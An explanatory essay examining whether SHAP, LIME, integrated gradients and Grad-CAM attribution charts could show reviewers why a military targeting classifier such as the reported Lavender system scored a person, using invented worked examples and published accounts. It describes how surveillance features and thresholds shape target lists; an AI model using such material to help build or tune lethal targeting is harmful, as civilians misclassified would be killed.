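# Contribution charts for machine-learned target scores: whether SHAP, LIME and gradient attributions show why a person was scored

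## Scores for people and the charts that explain them

A contribution chart is a bar chart that divides one output of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. If a bank's model gives a loan applicant a risk score of 62, the chart might show that missed payments added 20 points and a steady job subtracted 8. Data scientists draw these charts for models too complicated to follow by hand, and can calculate the bars in several ways. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. LIME fits a surrogate model, a simple model that approximates the complex one around a single case. Gradient methods measure how steeply the output rises or falls as each input changes.

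Armed forces have begun to use machine learning to suggest whom to attack, and some of the software reportedly scores each person by how closely they resemble known fighters. A reviewer, who is an analyst or officer, must then accept or reject each person the software suggests. The score alone gives the reviewer little basis for that decision. Contribution charts are one proposed remedy, but people disagree about whether they help, partly because people expect different things from the charts.

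### From records to a list

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to sort cases into classes. In targeting, the data are a large set of records about a population, such as which phone called which, where each handset was and when, and who belongs to the same chat group. Engineers join these records so that each person has one row of values, called features, which are the inputs to the classifier. A single phone-data feed can supply several features, such as the number of handsets a person used this year, where the phone is at night, and a count of calls to certain numbers.

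The classifier learns which combinations of features are common among people whom the military already lists as members of an armed group. It then gives everyone else a target score, which measures only how closely they resemble the people on that list.

The software lists a person only if their score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. Suppose 5,000 people in a city score above 90 and 40,000 score above 70. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 would make the list eight times longer, although nothing about those people had changed. The European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed, 2025) pointed out in its yearbook that even with an accurate system, a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate, while a high one would reduce the risk of killing civilians by mistake.

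### What outsiders know of Lavender

Most public information about a system of this kind comes from +972 Magazine's investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024), in which six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a program the army used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. According to these officers, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

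Accounts of the data roughly agree. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, then head of the signals intelligence unit 8200, described a "target machine" that would take in phone contacts, cellular data, photographs, social media connections and battlefield information. His examples of features that raise a rating include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, getting a new phone every few months and moving house often. The book does not mention Lavender, but three people who spoke to the Washington Post about Lavender, as relayed by The Jerusalem Post, named nearly the same factors and added the appearance of a person's name in Hamas files. Sariel also wrote that people choose the features at first and that the machine later finds its own. An officer can check a chart's bar labelled "new phone every few months", but a feature the machine built from thousands of call records may have no name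 that means anything to him.

The officers told +972 Magazine that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff hand-checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found the system 90 percent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. They said the army then approved its sweeping use. The 90 percent is the share of people in the sample whom the checkers judged to be correctly selected, by their own definition of affiliation and at the threshold then in use. One senior officer, B., said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that broader definitions of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers. People further down the ranking resemble known fighters less, so the error rate probably rose as the threshold fell. Even if it stayed at 10 percent, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there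 by mistake.

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person and checked only that the target was a man.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In reply to questions from the Guardian, it denied using AI to pick out terrorist operatives or to predict who might be one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. In a longer public statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) added that a person's inclusion in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for identifying him as a target. Under its rules, an analyst must make the identification, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides on the strike.

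These accounts conflict on whether there was a classifier, and here the evidence favours the magazine. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to lists of known militants, and said that his unit ranks the results and sets a threshold. Human Rights Watch, which examined the lecture for a question-and-answer document in September 2024, believes that the tool was either Lavender or something with the same underlying technology. It is much less certain how heavily officers relied on the ratings in late 2023. The evidence on that comes from unnamed sources, and the practice they describe would have broken the military's written rules.

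### Whether reviewers saw the reasons

The sources of +972 Magazine said they were not required to check why Lavender had made its choice or to look at the raw intelligence behind it. This does not establish whether the software could show why it had given a person a high rating, but none of the officers quoted on the review mentions a screen with reasons on it. B. checked for a male target by listening to a voice.

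Human Rights Watch had no access to Lavender either, and wrote that without such access nobody can know fully which data points raise a person's score. It also objected that machine-learning tools in general do not by design show how they arrive at an output, and said users ought to be able to check how a tool produced a result and from which data. This requirement nearly describes a contribution chart, though the organisation did not propose one.

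The closest thing to an official description of reviewers examining reasons concerns Habsora, or "the Gospel", a separate tool from Lavender that suggests buildings and other physical objects to analysts. The IDF says that analysts independently examine the basis of each Habsora suggestion in light of the sources it came from, but its passage on Lavender contains no similar statement. Looking up the sources also doesn't show how much each one counted. An analyst might find four sources behind a suggestion without knowing that it rested almost entirely on one of them.

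Newer reports have not filled the gap. *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Rachel Szor and Yuval Abraham, who also wrote the +972 investigation, includes testimony from 24 Israeli intelligence personnel and soldiers. Some of them sketch weapons-screen interfaces on notepads, according to the Los Angeles Times review *Troubling documentary 'NAZA' details Israel's AI-assisted airstrikes in Gaza* (2026), which does not mention whether those screens gave reasons for a score. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* faults the film for lacking independent verification and giving the military no chance to respond. In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (September 2026), Woodcock and Rehak, a legal researcher and a computer scientist who had published a paper on Lavender that June, still described the exact calculation of the score as unclear.

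As of October 2026, there is no public evidence that any deployed targeting system shows its reviewers a SHAP-style chart. This is only weak evidence that none do, because the Israeli military has given outsiders no access to its systems, as IEMed notes, and other armed forces are hardly more open. Researchers have learned what they know about contribution charts from other fields, where they can inspect the model and run experiments on it.

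A chart would address only part of the problem. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) distinguishes several reasons why an operator may be unable to see how an output arose. The model may leave no readable trace of its reasoning, the operator may not know what data went in, or the output may come from a chain of components that no one sees as a whole. Secrecy can also prevent operators from finding out, as can procedural failures such as a lack of time, training or any process for asking. A chart addresses the unreadable model and, to some extent, the unknown data. The officers in Gaza described a procedural failure, and an officer with 20 seconds and no duty to ask why would probably not have read the chart. The reported American use of the Maven Smart System against Iran in 2026 suggests that such time pressure is not limited to Gaza.

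### One person, one score, one chart

Suppose that a classifier uses three features, each either present (1) or absent (0). C is contact with a listed person, L is frequent presence near a flagged site, and H is frequent change of handset. The classifier computes

target score = 10 + 20C + 10L + 40CH

and the threshold is 50. The numbers are invented, and a real classifier could have hundreds of features and no formula that fits on a line. The last term is an interaction, an effect that two features have only in combination: frequent changes of handset add 40 points for a person who has contact with a listed person and nothing for anyone else. A man with all three features scores 10 + 20 + 10 + 40 = 80, so the software puts him forward.

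The reviewer does not see the formula. He sees the score, the threshold and a set of bars, with the longest at the top:

| Bar | Points |
|---|---|
| Contact with a listed person | +40 |
| Frequent change of handset | +20 |
| Frequent presence near a flagged site | +10 |
| Starting value | 10 |
| **Target score (threshold 50)** | **80** |

Each bar is a contribution, the share of the score that the method assigns to one feature or source. The method measures contributions against a reference, an input or population that programmers also call the baseline or the background data. The reference in this chart is an imagined person with none of the three features, who scores 10. With a different reference, such as the average resident, the man's score would still be 80 but his bars would be different. SHAP divides a joint effect of two features equally between them, so it adds half of the interaction's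 40 points to contact and half to handsets. The scoring formula itself doesn't assign those points to either feature.

Researchers judge such a chart by two standards that are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. A chart can meet either standard without meeting the other. A chart that gave all 70 points above the starting value to contact with a listed person would look sensible to many analysts but would misrepresent the model. The 20 points for changing handsets might look absurd to an analyst who knows Gaza, where people change phones all the time in war, as one of +972 Magazine's sources remarked. But the model did use the handsets, and that bar is more useful to the reviewer than a convincing one would be, because it gives him grounds to doubt the score.

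### What a reviewer may want to know

A reviewer may bring three questions to the chart. One is what moved the model's score, which contribution methods are meant to answer. For the man who scores 80, contact moved the score most, followed by handsets and then the flagged site, all relative to the reference.

Another question is what would change the score. Suppose the reviewer learns that the handset record is wrong because the man's brother had been using the phones. He subtracts the 20-point bar from 80, gets 60, and concludes that the man still belongs on the list. But the formula gives 10 + 20 + 10 = 40, which is below the threshold, because removing the handset changes removes the whole 40-point interaction and the bar includes only half of it. If the contact record is wrong instead, the score falls by 60 points to 20, although the bar is 40 points. Subtracting the bar gives the correct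 score only for the flagged site, which is not part of the interaction. A reviewer who uses the bars this way could approve an attack on a man whom the corrected data would have taken off the list.

The last question is whether this person is a lawful target. Under the IDF's own rules and the law they cite, that depends on whether the person is a member of an organised armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities. None of the three features is membership or direct participation. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, police and civil defence workers, people with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people whose phone had once belonged to an operative. A civil defence worker with a listed cousin, a job near a flagged site and a run of lost phones would score 80 in the example. Even if his chart were faithful to the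 model, it would be the same as that of a fighter with the same three features.

Researchers disagree about how useful such charts are, and hold three main views. Some argue that a well-justified rule can divide a score among its sources, and that the result gives a reviewer real information about the model. Critics of after-the-fact explanation reply that with stakes this high, nobody should rely on an opaque score, and that a score simple enough to read directly should replace it. A more practical group judges an explanation, regardless of its mathematics, by whether analysts accept the right people and reject the wrong ones more often with it than without it.

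## First view: a score can be divided among its sources

In the example, 40 of the man's 80 points belong to contact and handsets jointly, and a chart with one bar per feature has to divide them between the two. Defenders of contribution charts believe there is a principled way to do that.

The idea of dividing a score among its sources comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing money that people earn together when what each person adds depends on who else is there. Each person's share is the amount by which the group's earnings rise when that person joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. Several research groups later applied the rule to statistical models, treating the features as the people and the model's output as the money. The best-known version is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced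 in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

### Averaging over every order

In the example, the players are the man's three features. Replacing the reference person's features with the man's, one at a time, raises the score from 10 to 80. Each row of the table shows how many points each feature adds in one of the six possible orders.

| Order of adding | Contact | Handsets | Flagged site |
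|---|---|---|---|
| Contact, handsets, site | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Contact, site, handsets | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Site, contact, handsets | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Site, handsets, contact | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Handsets, contact, site | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Handsets, site, contact | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| **Average** | **40** | **20** | **10** |

The flagged site adds 10 points in every order, since its effect does not depend on the other two. Contact adds 20 if it comes before the handsets and 60 if it comes after them. The interaction appears only once both are present, so its 40 points count toward whichever of the two comes later. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each averages 20 of the 40 points.

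For a model with M features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that excludes i. |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the score when the model has only those features. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the group's score, and the fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Contact has four such groups. It adds 20 to the score of the empty group (weight 1/3), 20 to the site alone (1/6), 60 to the handsets alone (1/6), and 60 to the site and handsets together (1/3). The weighted sum is 40, as in the table.

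v(S) is awkward to define because a classifier needs a value in every column, including those outside S. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average score the model would give to people who share the man's values on the features in S, so the starting value is everyone's average score. This average is hard to compute, so programs often fill the missing columns with values from other people's records, which treats the features as independent. The worked example uses a still simpler method, a single fixed reference person. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these methods and note that the first two agree only when the features are independent. Phone habits and contacts are unlikely to be, so the choice of method can change the bars.

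### Why this split and not another

Plenty of rules would divide 70 points among three features. Lundberg and Lee's case for Shapley's rule rests on a theorem about every explanation of the form

g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

where each z is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is the starting value, and the other φs are the bars. Any contribution chart has this form. They ask three things of it.

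Local accuracy means that the starting value and the bars add up to the score, as 10, 40, 20 and 10 add up to 80. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case gets a bar of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its bar must not get shorter. By their theorem, once the analyst has chosen how to represent missing features, only Shapley's formula has all three properties.

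Comparing the lengths of bars makes little sense without consistency. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with a small medical model that gives patients with both fever and cough a risk of 80 and all others a risk of 0. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is 20. The model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number, and it asks about fever first. An older method, by a programmer named Saabas, follows the questions in order. For a patient with both symptoms, learning of the fever raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, so fever gets 20 points. Learning of the cough then raises it from 40 to 80, so cough gets 40.

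Now suppose that a cough adds another 10 points to the risk whether or not there is a fever. A retrained tree splits on cough first, and the older method gives cough 25 points and fever 40. Cough's bar has shrunk from 40 to 25 even though cough now matters more to the model. SHAP averages over both orders of the symptoms. It gives each symptom 30 points in the original model, and gives cough 35 and fever 30 in the changed one.

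The theorem leaves out a condition that matters for the example. It builds on a 1985 proof by the economist H. Peyton Young, who also required symmetry, meaning that two features that play the same part must get equal bars. Lundberg and Lee treat symmetry as redundant. But a rule that always added contact first, then the site, then the handsets would give bars of 20, 10 and 40. These add up to the right total, and no bar shrinks when its feature comes to matter more. Only symmetry excludes this rule. Dividing the 40 joint points equally is therefore a decision to treat partners alike, which is a sensible default but doesn't follow from the classifier.

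Defenders can also point out that people find the equal split natural. Lundberg and colleagues showed the fever-and-cough tree to 34 online workers, told them that both symptoms together had raised someone's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points. The most common answer was 30 each. In two similar tests, Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an older method for neural networks. In one of them, three men win $5 because the best of them answered five questions correctly, while the others answered four and none. SHAP gives them $3, $2 and nothing. These studies measured plausibility on puzzles small enough to solve mentally, so they support the fairness of the rule more than its usefulness for a classifier with hundreds of features.

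### LIME: a simple model fitted nearby

LIME relies on a different idea, that even a complicated model may behave simply close to one case. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) named terrorism detection and medical diagnosis as tasks in which acting on a prediction on blind faith could be catastrophic.

The program first rewrites the case as a row of switches, each standing for something a person can recognise, such as a word in a text or a patch of an image. It makes many altered copies with some of the switches off, and runs each copy through the classifier to get its score. Then it gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original, and fits a surrogate model to the weighted copies. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum with a limit on how many features it may use, and its weights become the bars. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate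 g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, z runs over the altered copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), in which D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. A small σ makes the neighbourhood narrow.

The man in the example has only eight versions, ranging from all of his features to none. If all eight count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum has bars of 40 for contact, 20 for handsets and 10 for the site, the same as SHAP. But its starting value is 0, so it predicts 70 when the true score is 80. A weighted sum cannot represent an interaction, so the fit spreads the resulting error over all eight versions, including the one with all of his features.

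Narrowing the neighbourhood removes the error and changes the bars. If D² is the number of features switched off, σ = 1 gives bars of 49, 29 and 10 and a prediction of 77. At σ = 0.5 the bars are 59, 39 and 10, and the prediction is almost exactly 80. As σ shrinks further, the bars approach 60, 40 and 10, and the starting value approaches −30.

Those last numbers are the points the man would lose if a single feature turned out to be wrong. A reviewer who learned that the brother had been using the phones could subtract the 40-point bar and get the right score, whereas subtracting SHAP's 20-point bar would give the wrong one. But the bars now total 110 points, although the man is only 70 above the reference, because the interaction counts in full towards both contact and handsets. A reviewer who found both records wrong and subtracted both bars would get −20, while the formula gives 20.

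The bars therefore depend on σ, which the user or the software sets, and no theorem determines the right value. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggested measuring the misfit and showing it to the user. In the equal-weights version, that would mean printing the 10-point gap beside the chart.

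### Computing SHAP for a real classifier

Shapley's formula covers every possible group of features. Three features make eight groups and thirty make more than a billion, and a person's row in a targeting database could easily have more than thirty columns. Nobody can evaluate the formula directly at that size, so in practice SHAP is a collection of shortcuts.

KernelSHAP, which works for any model, is LIME with different weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the regression has no complexity penalty and weights a group of k features out of M by

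(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

then the bars it produces are exactly the Shapley values. Here "M choose k" is the number of different groups of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty group and the full one, which in practice forces the fit to pass through the starting value and the actual score. With ten features, a group of one or nine weighs 70 times as much as a group of five. Nearly empty and nearly full groups tell the most about a single feature, since they show what it adds at the very start or at the very end.

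In the man's case, all six groups between empty and full have the same weight, 1/3. Contact adds 20 points when it comes first, and removing it from the full set lowers the score by 60. The least-squares fit gives it the midpoint, 40. Handsets add nothing when they come first and 40 when they come last, which gives 20. The site adds 10 both ways and gets 10. For a large model, the program samples groups instead of trying them all, so the bars are estimates.

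TreeSHAP avoids the sampling, but it works only for models made of decision trees. These models often perform best on tables with one row per person and a meaningful value in each column. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) reports that tree models were more accurate than neural networks and linear models on all three of its medical datasets. When a tree splits on a feature outside the group S, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Doing this separately for every group would take time proportional to T × L × 2^M, for T trees with up to L leaves each and M features. TreeSHAP instead tracks all the groups in a single pass down each tree, which cuts the time to about T × L × D², where D is the depth of the trees. In the 2018 tests, it took 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction from a model with 1,000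 trees, each 10 levels deep, and 100 features.

The result is exact in the sense that running the algorithm twice on the same model and person gives the same bars. It still depends on how the algorithm fills in missing features, and the TreeExplainer program offers more than one way to do this. Deep SHAP approximates the contributions for neural networks by passing them backwards through the network layer by layer.

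This no longer requires special skill. Basu (2025), in *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*, used a Portuguese bank's records of 45,211 telephone sales contacts to train a tree model with 15 features that predicts who will open a deposit account, then computed the bars with two lines of code. The data have the same structure as the rows described in accounts of Lavender, though a wrong prediction here leads only to an unwanted sales call.

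### Showing the joint points separately

To address the complaint that one bar per feature hides interactions, the same researchers propose SHAP interaction values, which also give each pair of features a bar. For the man, the program would report 20 points for contact alone, 10 for the site, 0 for handsets alone, and 40 for contact and handsets together. These are the terms of the scoring formula, so a reviewer who saw them would know that losing either the contact record or the handset record removes all 40 joint points.

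There seems to be little reason to show the man's reviewer anything else. With a real classifier the chart gets crowded, since 100 features have 4,950 pairs. The method also spreads any interaction among three features over the pairs. A chart could list only the few largest pairs and put the other interactions back into the single-feature bars or into a row marked "other".

Many classifiers compute a score in log-odds and then convert it to a probability, and SHAP programs often divide the log-odds. The bars add up on that scale, but a bar of a given length doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. A bar of 1 raises the probability from 50 to 73 percent for a person who starts at log-odds of 0, but from 88 to 95 percent for a person who starts at 2. If a system showed its reviewers a rating from 1 to 100, as Lavender reportedly did, its designers would have to divide the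 rating itself or explain why the bars use a different scale.

### Following the slope

Neural networks allow another approach because their output changes smoothly, or nearly so, as the inputs change. The gradient is the slope of the score with respect to each feature. Programmers already use slopes to train the network, so finding them for one person takes little computation. This approach does not work for decision trees, because their output moves in jumps and the slope is zero almost everywhere.

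Taking a gradient in the example means treating C, L and H as if they could have any value between 0 and 1. At the man's own values, the slope is 60 for contact (20 + 40H), 40 for handsets (40C) and 10 for the site. LIME's bars approach these slopes as its neighbourhood narrows, and the slopes total 110 for the same reason.

Plain gradients fail when a score levels off. Suppose each handset up to the third raises a person's score, and further ones make no difference. For a man with five handsets the slope is zero, so the chart shows no bar for handsets even if they put him over the threshold. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so at x = 2 the gradient gives x no credit for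 the rise. They require a property they call sensitivity, which means that if the case and the reference differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature must get a nonzero contribution.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along the whole way from the reference to the case. For a model F, a case x and a reference x′, the contribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

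As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the case x. The program averages the slope for feature i along this line and multiplies the average by the feature's total change. In the man's case, the slope for contact rises steadily from 20 to 60 and averages 40. The slope for handsets rises from 0 to 40 and averages 20, and the slope for the site stays at 10. Each feature changes from 0 to 1, so the bars equal these averages.

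A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps, between 20 and 300 in the authors' experience. Exact integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the score and the reference score, a property the authors call completeness. With 20 steps, the contributions in the example are 41, 21 and 10, which add up to 72 points, two more than they should. The authors advise developers to check the sum and raise the number of steps if it is off.

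Another of their requirements is that two networks with the same output for every input should give the same chart, even if they are built differently. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method, can break this rule. With such a method, a reviewer's chart could change after a software rewrite that left every score the same.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method, integrated gradients, is in a certain sense the only right one. They claimed that every method with certain desirable properties must add up slopes along some path from the reference to the case, and that only the straight path treats symmetrical features alike. Other mathematicians later found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the argument in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* and gave four sets of requirements, each of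 which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. One set consists of linearity, completeness, a rule that unused features get nothing, and a combination of symmetry and monotonicity.

SHAP and integrated gradients each have a uniqueness proof, yet they can disagree. Take a score equal to the smaller of two numbers, with both at 0 in the reference and at 1 and 3 in the case. The score rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits the whole increase to the first number, because it is always the smaller one along the straight path, while Shapley's rule credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective". Their objections to Shapley's rule for neural networks were practical. It takes far more computation, and it tests the network on mixtures of case and reference that may be unlike anything in its training data.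 When features are yes-or-no, the second objection also applies to integrated gradients, because its path includes people with half a contact and half a flagged site.

| Method | Contact | Handsets | Site | Starting value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| LIME, all versions equal | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| LIME, very narrow | 60 | 40 | 10 | −30 | 80 |
| Gradient | 60 | 40 | 10 | none | – |
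| Integrated gradients | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

All the methods rank the features in the same order and differ only in how they treat the interaction. SHAP and integrated gradients divide it between the features involved, while plain gradients and LIME with a narrow kernel credit all of it to each one. The methods would agree less on a real classifier than on this example, which has only three simple yes-or-no features.

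### Heat maps for images

Yossi Sariel proposed feeding photographs, among other data, into his "target machine". A bar chart makes little sense for a score computed from an image, because no single pixel means anything to a viewer. Researchers instead draw a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture that marks the regions that raised the score.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the slopes inside the network. A typical image classifier passes a picture through layers of filters, and each filter in the last such layer produces a small grid showing where its pattern, such as a wheel or an ear, appears. Grad-CAM computes how steeply the score for the chosen class rises with each value in a filter's grid, and averages these slopes into one weight for that filter. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds up the grids and sets negative values to zero, which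 leaves only the regions that count towards the class. The program stretches the resulting coarse map, 14 by 14 squares in the networks tested, over the picture. Unlike the bars, the squares do not add up to the score.

Their best demonstration used a classifier that told doctors from nurses, trained on 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the same source but reached only 82 percent accuracy on a different test set. The heat maps showed that it looked at faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women, so the classifier had learned to recognise gender. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90 percent on a more balanced test set.

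The same techniques have been used in military research on vehicle recognition. *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, a paper by Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, applied attribution maps to six neural networks that recognise ten types of military ground vehicle in radar images. The networks were between 87 and 94 percent accurate. The researchers value the maps as a way to see whether a network uses the vehicle or irrelevant parts of the image, but they advise approaching them "with hesitancy" and measuring how far each explanation deserves trust. The study was done in a laboratory on a public-style benchmark and did not examine what operators see in the field.

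### What defenders claim for the charts

The strongest argument for dividing scores in a targeting system is probably that the contributions add up to the score's difference from the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues stress that this matters for any score used as a number, such as an insurance premium, and a target score is used that way because the software compares it with a threshold. An analyst can also add up the contributions of features that share a source. If the contact and handset features both come from the same phone-data feed, that feed accounts for 60 of the man's 70 points above the reference. A list of sources would not show this, and seeing it on the chart might lead the analyst to look for something independent of the phones.

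Instead of adding up features in this way, a programmer could treat each source as one player and apply Shapley's rule to the sources directly. The two procedures give the same answer for the man, but they can differ when three or more features interact across sources, so the designers would have to choose one.

Defenders also value the common format. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, all produce explanations of the same additive form, so the same kind of chart could still be used if a neural network replaced a tree model. However, the shared format can hide differences between methods. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and ask researchers to report the reference and the other choices behind each result. On a reviewer's screen, a line of small print could name the method and the comparison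 group.

LIME and KernelSHAP can also produce charts for any classifier that can be run on altered inputs. An army could therefore ask for charts from a contractor's system even if it may not read the code, and could replace the classifier without retraining its reviewers on a new display. Speed depends on the model. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for one image from a large neural network. Even the officer who took 20 seconds per person could tolerate a three-second wait, but not a ten-minute one.

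The best evidence for this view comes from finding errors in models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts in a Christian discussion group from posts in an atheist one, and it scored 94 percent on held-back posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, almost always in the atheist group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right only 57 percent of the time. A version trained on cleaned data scored 89 percent on the original test and 69 percent on the web pages. Choosing by test accuracy alone would have meant picking the worse classifier. Most of the online workers who saw the explanations side by side picked the better one, although they knew nothing about machine learning.

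Something similar could easily happen with target scores. Intelligence services watch known militants more closely than other people, so a classifier might learn to treat a thick file as a sign of militancy. The classifier would then look accurate on any test drawn from the same files. An analyst who knows how his own service collects data would recognize the problem from a long bar labelled "number of intercepted calls on record".

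In another of their experiments, 27 graduate students with training in machine learning judged a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves. The researchers had deliberately trained it on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, so it had learned to detect snow instead. After seeing ten predictions, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without the explanations, and the flaw was very crude.

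SHAP also revealed subtler faults in hospital data. Lundberg and colleagues (2019) used records of 147,000 procedures to predict how long operations would take. They applied SHAP to the model's error instead of its output, so each bar showed how much a feature helped or harmed accuracy. As a test, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the overall error rate, but the plot for one of the rooms jumped when it occurred. They also found a real fault this way, a temporary problem in the records system that had corrupted the data on general anaesthesia.

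This kind of monitoring requires engineers to learn the true outcome of every case. A hospital always finds out how long an operation took, but an army seldom finds out for certain whether a man on its list was a fighter, especially after killing him.

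## Second view: use a score that can be read directly

SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods describe a classifier after it is built, without changing it. Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when a decision can seriously harm people, nobody should rely on a black box, a model that is either too complicated for anyone to follow or a company's secret. In her view, people should build a model they can read instead.

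### Why an added explanation must be wrong somewhere

Her central argument is that an explanation simpler than the model must disagree with it in some cases. If it agreed in every case, it would be the model in a readable form, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with its model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a reader who can't tell which cases it gets wrong has little reason to trust it in any of them.

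This argument fits surrogate models best, because anyone can check a surrogate's predictions against the classifier's. A defender of SHAP can answer that the man's chart only divides one score into parts that add up to it exactly, and doesn't predict anyone's score. Rudin would call such a chart a summary of predictions, and she would like researchers to stop calling it an "explanation". The summary can mislead a reviewer who treats it as the model and subtracts a bar to correct a wrong record. No set of three bars could give the right result for every such correction, because contact and handsets affect the score jointly. Mathematicians have since proved more general limits on attribution methods.

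A surrogate can also reproduce a model's scores using features the model doesn't use. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, included race as a feature, and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race, except through age and criminal history, which correlate with it. The linear model would then describe a pattern in the scores but not how COMPAS calculates them. If an army fitted a surrogate to its target scores and included each person's home district, the district could get a long bar even if the classifier never used addresses.

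Rudin also worries about people combining an opaque score with other knowledge. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for it themselves, and she suspects that many don't know it is left out. Similarly, someone reviewing a target may know that the man drives an ambulance. If the reviewer can read the whole rule, he can see that it doesn't include occupation. If the score is opaque, he can't tell whether the classifier has already picked up the job from the man's movements, or whether that raised or lowered the score.

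Errors in the data are another problem. COMPAS uses more than 130 items per person. If each item has a 1 percent chance of a typing mistake, about 73 percent of people have at least one mistake in their record, compared with 3 percent for a score with three items. Many of the mistakes in the longer record would hardly change the score, but the ones that do are hard to find.

### Scores short enough to read

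A rule list is a chain of if-then statements that the reader follows from the top until one applies. Rudin's example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, then for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

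A program called CORELS found the list by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ = 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS relies on theorems that rule out large groups of lists at once. On the Florida data it found the best list in under a minute.

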